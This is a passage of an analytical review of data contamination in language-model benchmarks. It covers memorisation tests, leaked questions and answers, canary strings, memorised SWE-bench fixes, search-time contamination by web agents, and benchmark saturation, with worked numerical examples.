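Rewording reduced the drop by two to four points, but GPT-4o mini still lost five points after its cutoff. This is the expected result if models memorise facts. A model that has memorised who won an election can answer however the question is phrased, so rewording removes only the advantage that comes from familiar wording.

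### Blocked recall or no need for it

The model-written questions about research papers may never have depended on recall. They require a derivation of several steps, so remembering the wording of a paper's abstract doesn't help much. Of the 500 wrong answers the researchers examined, 51% misapplied a theory or formula, 42% misread the problem and 7% contained a calculation error. These errors are consistent with the questions testing reasoning, but they don't show how the models reached their correct answers.

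The researchers used influence functions to look for traces of the papers inside a model. These functions estimate how much each training document affected the probability of a given answer. The researchers chose OLMo2-7B-Instruct because its training data is public, and picked 40 papers it had trained on. For each paper, they made one fill-in-the-blank question and one model-written question, and ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents by influence. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. It was in the top three for all the fill-in-the-blank questions and 25% of the model-written ones.

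The researchers see this as support for blocked recall, but it fits the other explanation equally well. If a question requires general mathematical skill, many training documents will have contributed to the answer and no single paper will stand out. The result for the blanks is also unsurprising, because each question repeats most of the abstract. The rankings measure influence rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether training on a paper helped the model answer correctly.

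A training experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a copy of a model on half of the papers, then ask it original and reworded questions about all of them. If training on a paper helps the model answer only the original questions, rewording blocks recall. If it helps with neither kind, the questions didn't depend on recall. In both cases, memory wouldn't inflate the score on the reworded questions. The concern is that memory does inflate it, and that scores don't drop on newer papers only because the questions about them are easier. Zhang, Dev and colleagues themselves say that a benchmark can be contaminated even if scores don't decay.

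### Steady scores as evidence of a clean benchmark

A model's score can stay steady on newer questions even if it memorised many of the old ones. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no visible decline on recent exams and treats this as evidence that contamination is not the main explanation for high scores. But new medical exams mostly test established knowledge, so a model can answer a new question about a well-known disease using what it learned from textbooks.

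*InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, plots the average score on all problems released from a given year onwards and then moves the starting year forward. For six models, the score changed gradually. However, averaging across years smooths out the sudden drop that the plot is meant to detect. Suppose a model scores 60% on each year's problems from 2020 to 2024 and 40% on those from 2025, with the same number of problems each year. As the starting year advances, the average goes from 56.7% to 56%, 55%, 53.3%, 50% and 40%. Most of that curve looks like a gentle decline, although the model's accuracy fell by 20 points in a single year. Plotting each year separately would show the drop.

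Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *RPC-Bench*, but they compare older and newer models instead of older and newer questions. Their benchmark asks about computer science papers, using questions from peer reviews and answers from the papers' authors. The 200 test papers are all from 2024. They argue that if high scores came mainly from memory, each newer model should do better than the one before, and they found that this wasn't always so. The table shows their combined measure of correctness and completeness.

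| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 68.2 | GPT-5.2: 65.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4: 58.5 | Claude 4.5: 64.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5: 60.8 | Gemini 3: 61.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 56.3 | V3.2: 56.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5: 59.2 | GLM-4.7: 53.0 |

Three of the five later models did score higher. Chen and colleagues point out that Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 gave less concise answers, but conciseness is weak evidence of whether a model remembers the paper.

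Their prediction also doesn't follow from contamination. If both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 trained on the 2024 papers, memory would raise both scores, and the later model would have no extra advantage. GPT-5.2's score could still be lower for another reason, such as a change in how it writes answers. Developers also try to improve reasoning with each new model, so by the same logic the uneven scores would be evidence that the benchmark doesn't test reasoning.

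A more direct check would be to write questions in the same way about papers published after all these models came out. If the models did equally well on these questions, and people found both sets equally difficult, that would be much better evidence that memory of the 2024 papers had contributed little to the models' original scores.

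## What happens to new text after a benchmark is released

A benchmark that is free of contamination at release may not stay that way. Its questions can enter the training data of later models, people keep writing about the books it uses, and a model with web access can look up the answers during the test. Designers can slow this, but every defence makes the benchmark more expensive, harder to check or harder to compare over time.

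### How questions and answers spread

Most designers put their questions and answers online so that other researchers can use them. Crawlers and people then copy them, so deleting the original does little. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used web searches to look for leaked test questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and found that between 1% and 47% had leaked, depending on the benchmark. Models were much more accurate on the leaked questions in two of the benchmarks, but leaks made little difference on MMLU, so the amount of leakage is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

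The answers can leak even if the questions never leave the designer's computer. A novel published last month has a few reviews, but a year later it may have a detailed plot summary on Wikipedia, reading-group guides and a film. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five routes by which answers reach a model, and argue that keeping the test set private closes only one of them, the leak of the questions themselves. The other four are the source material for the questions, later knowledge of how an event turned out, familiarity with the type of question, and answers that the model finds during the test. For a benchmark about published novels, the source material is probably the biggest problem, because the designer can't stop people from discussing a book.

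Filters can also miss reworded questions, because they usually look for long sequences of words that match the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. A developer could do this by accident, because a model that has memorised a benchmark may produce versions of its questions when asked to write practice questions.

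Testing a model can also leak the benchmark. To test a commercial model, the tester sends every question to the developer's servers, along with the source text if it is a reading test. If the developer trains on these prompts, even an unpublished story is no longer new to its next model. The answer key stays with the tester, but the developer may store the model's replies, many of which are correct. A tester can choose a service whose terms rule out training on prompts, but can't check whether the company follows them. Open-weight models avoid this problem because testers can run them on their own computers.

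### MuSiQue in 2021 and 2025

*MuSiQue* (2021) introduced about 25,000 questions that each require two to four facts from different Wikipedia passages. One of them is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The reader has to learn from one passage that Sam Nujoma was the first president, and from another that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him.

The researchers wanted questions that a model could not answer without the passages. They started with existing single-fact questions and trained language models of the time to answer the first step of each chain without its passage. They dropped that step if the models' answers overlapped too much with the correct one. They also dropped many second steps that a model could answer from the passages with the first step's answer hidden.

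The filter worked at the time, when a small model given only the finished questions scored 4.6 out of 100 on F1, the measure of word overlap that SynthWorlds also uses. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) later tested Llama 3.3 70B on 1,000 of the questions without any documents, and it scored 26.1. The table compares this with two similar benchmarks made from Wikipedia, and with LV-Eval, whose designers replaced keywords and phrases to make memorised answers useless.

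| Benchmark | Small model, questions only (2021) | Llama 3.3 70B, no documents (2025) | Llama 3.3 70B, best search method (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 4.6 | 26.1 | 48.6 |
| HotpotQA | 19.6 | 47.3 | 75.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.0 | 42.8 | 71.8 |
| LV-Eval | not tested | 6.0 | 12.9 |

On MuSiQue, Llama reached more than half of its best score without reading anything. Gu and colleagues point out that researchers still use the benchmark widely, and argue that this makes it hard to tell whether higher scores reflect better reasoning and searching.

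The rise from 4.6 to 26.1 could have happened without MuSiQue's questions leaking. Its facts come from Wikipedia, which developers were already using as training data in 2021. The filter removed what the models of that time could answer from memory, but a much larger model has memorised more of Wikipedia. Scores without documents also rose on the other two Wikipedia benchmarks, which fits this explanation, although their questions may have leaked too. In either case, the filter that worked in 2021 no longer worked well by 2025.

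Llama scored 6.0 on LV-Eval without documents, again about half of its best score with a search method (12.9). The low score may mostly reflect how hard the questions are, so it is weak evidence that replacing keywords works. The experiment also included only 124 LV-Eval questions, too few for a precise comparison.

### Withholding, encrypting and marking the data

The NoCha team has published only its questions about four classic novels. Anyone who wants a score on the rest must ask the team to run the test. This keeps those questions away from crawlers, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The public questions are a poor substitute because GPT-4o judged about 80% of their claims correctly without seeing the books.

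Glockner and colleagues published all of NeoQA in encrypted form. A crawler that downloads the file gets only unreadable characters, but researchers with the key can decrypt it with little effort and check every question. However, one person who posts a decrypted copy can undo this protection. The benchmark's licence therefore forbids people to distribute altered versions. This also prevents a researcher who finds a wrong answer from publishing a corrected version without permission, and it doesn't stop anyone who ignores the licence.

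A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it protects only copies that still include it, and only if developers run the filter. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found copies of two difficult benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, from which other people had removed the string. A marker also doesn't help developers filter out a plot summary of a benchmark text, because the summary's writer may never have heard of the benchmark and so would have no reason to include the string.

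### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows both the danger of publishing everything and the value of being able to check it. In each of its 500 tasks, a model has to fix a reported problem in open-source software. The problems and the original programmers' fixes are on public websites. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, explains why it stopped reporting scores on it.

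OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to make them reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this happened on, or how much memorisation raised the models' scores.

Secondary writing also revealed answers here. One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter was added to the software around version 4.1, information that appears in the release notes.

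OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Most of the flaws were tests that reject correct solutions or require something the description doesn't mention. If a model could pass the flawed tasks only by remembering details of the original fixes, a model without such memories could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models had little room left to improve without memorisation.

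Three engineers reviewed every task before the benchmark came out in 2024, but the designers' own checks missed many flaws. Nobody outside the team can find such mistakes in a secret benchmark. A team could show the questions to a few trusted reviewers, but users would still have to rely on the reviewers' word.

### Replacing the questions

Designers can also keep writing new questions, accepting that old ones will leak. RealTimeQA does this every week, and LiveBench, which covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, replaces questions regularly. Glockner and colleagues argue that recent data only postpones the problem until developers train new models, and that frequent updates make progress hard to track.

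*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents, which are models that look for information on the web over many steps. Its 335 human-written questions each depend on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. To reduce the chance that a model already knew the answers, the researchers left out widely reported events. Three people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes.

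Without web access, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. On BrowseComp, an older benchmark of the same kind, one model without web access answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With web access, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, and they ranked differently. People needed about the same effort for both sets, so the new questions don't seem to be much harder in themselves. But the web may contain fewer pages about an obscure recent event, which could also make searching less successful.

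The protection that new text gives a benchmark doesn't last long. All the facts behind the questions were public by May 2026, when the researchers released their paper, so a model with a later training cutoff may have learned the answers. The researchers keep archived versions so that others can repeat their tests, but these become outdated like any other fixed benchmark.

New questions also make scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 70% on a benchmark's January questions, and a later model, B, scores 65% on its June questions. If A would score only 60% on the June questions, then B is the better model and its score is lower because the questions are harder. The tester can check this by running A on the June questions, but that costs money and is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. Keeping some January questions in the June set would also help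 the tester compare the two models, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

### Regenerating the whole set

If a program writes the benchmark, the designer can replace all of it at once. PhantomWiki can create a new world in seconds for every test. The first version of SynthWorlds cost $372, and Gu and colleagues can cheaply generate new ones by choosing other invented names or starting from different Wikidata subjects. Scores on different versions should be easier to compare than scores on news from different months, because the same program sets the difficulty. A tester can also run a model on several versions to see how much its score varies by chance.

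Changing the facts as well as the names is safer. If only the names change, a model that has memorised the first version might still recognise the facts, just as models recognise altered novels. People also need to check each new version, because a language model can introduce new errors every time it writes the pages.

Regeneration doesn't prevent models from learning the type of question. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers decide in advance on changes that shouldn't affect the skill being measured, such as new names, different numbers or irrelevant extra clauses, and then report scores on both the original and the altered questions. A clear difference between the scores is evidence, but not proof, that the model relies on familiar patterns.

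### Finding the answers during the test

A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers online even if the benchmark is newer than the model's training cutoff. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). They checked the web address of every page the agents retrieved to find copies of these benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. The designers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to their own files on the site, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies.

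Questions with leaked answers might be easier than the others, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the total score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point (3.4% of 15).

The true effect may be larger, because the check missed copies on other websites. The researchers also found that scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell when they limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, so later pages had helped. Some of these later pages may have contained leaked answers, but others may have been useful sources.

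Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the content of web pages rather than only their addresses. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks and had another model judge whether each page gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions that many websites reproduce, the agent found leaked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% just after. The 19% figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

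One estimate is that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This estimate is less reliable than a test that blocks the leaks, because it compares different groups of questions and assumes that they are equally difficult.

A model may find many answers online that it could have given without searching. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

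Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions are about articles in PubMed.

A reading test is compromised if the model finds a study guide or the answer key online, but not if it finds the source text, which it already has. The simplest defence is to switch off web access. If searching is part of the test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents and publishing a record of each agent's searches and the pages it opened. A fixed collection is less like the real web, however.

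Designers can't rule out this kind of leak when they release a benchmark, because it depends on what a model does during a particular test. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to report, next to each score, what they did to prevent it. They had people examine 41 documents, including AI developers' reports and evaluation papers, and none addressed all five of their leak routes.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

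Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks to find out what makes them saturate. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to show which model is better. The researchers measured this with an index between 0 and 1:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

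The index gets closer to 1 as the top five scores get closer together relative to the expected random error. The researchers calculated this error as if the number of questions in each test were the square root of the actual number, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%. The formula treats the test as if it had about 32 questions, which gives a standard error of 8.2 points. R, the 4-point gap divided by the standard error, is then 0.49, and the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.45 points and the index would be below 0.001. The researchers' choice of how many questions to count affects the order of the benchmarks much less than it affects the index in this example, but a label such as "highly saturated" depends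 heavily on it.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Public and private benchmarks had similar scores, so Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test data private doesn't seem to prevent saturation. But only four benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference.

The study gives designers a reason not to expect a benchmark to stay useful just because it is private. But even with more private benchmarks, its result wouldn't show that secrecy fails to prevent leaks. Scores can also bunch together without a leak, when all the leading models learn to do the task. A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated, if one model has memorised the answers and moves ahead of the others.

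Age and the number of questions predicted saturation best. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Leaks could contribute to this difference, but so could general progress and developers' efforts to do well on familiar tests, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation index falls as the number of questions rises.

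A designer could test more directly how much secrecy helps by publishing a random half of the questions and withholding the rest. The two halves should be equally difficult, so a model that does clearly better on the published half has probably trained on those questions or on copies of them. With 500 questions in each half and an accuracy of about 60%, a difference of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance. This comparison wouldn't detect leaks from the books or from writing about them, because both halves ask about the same books.
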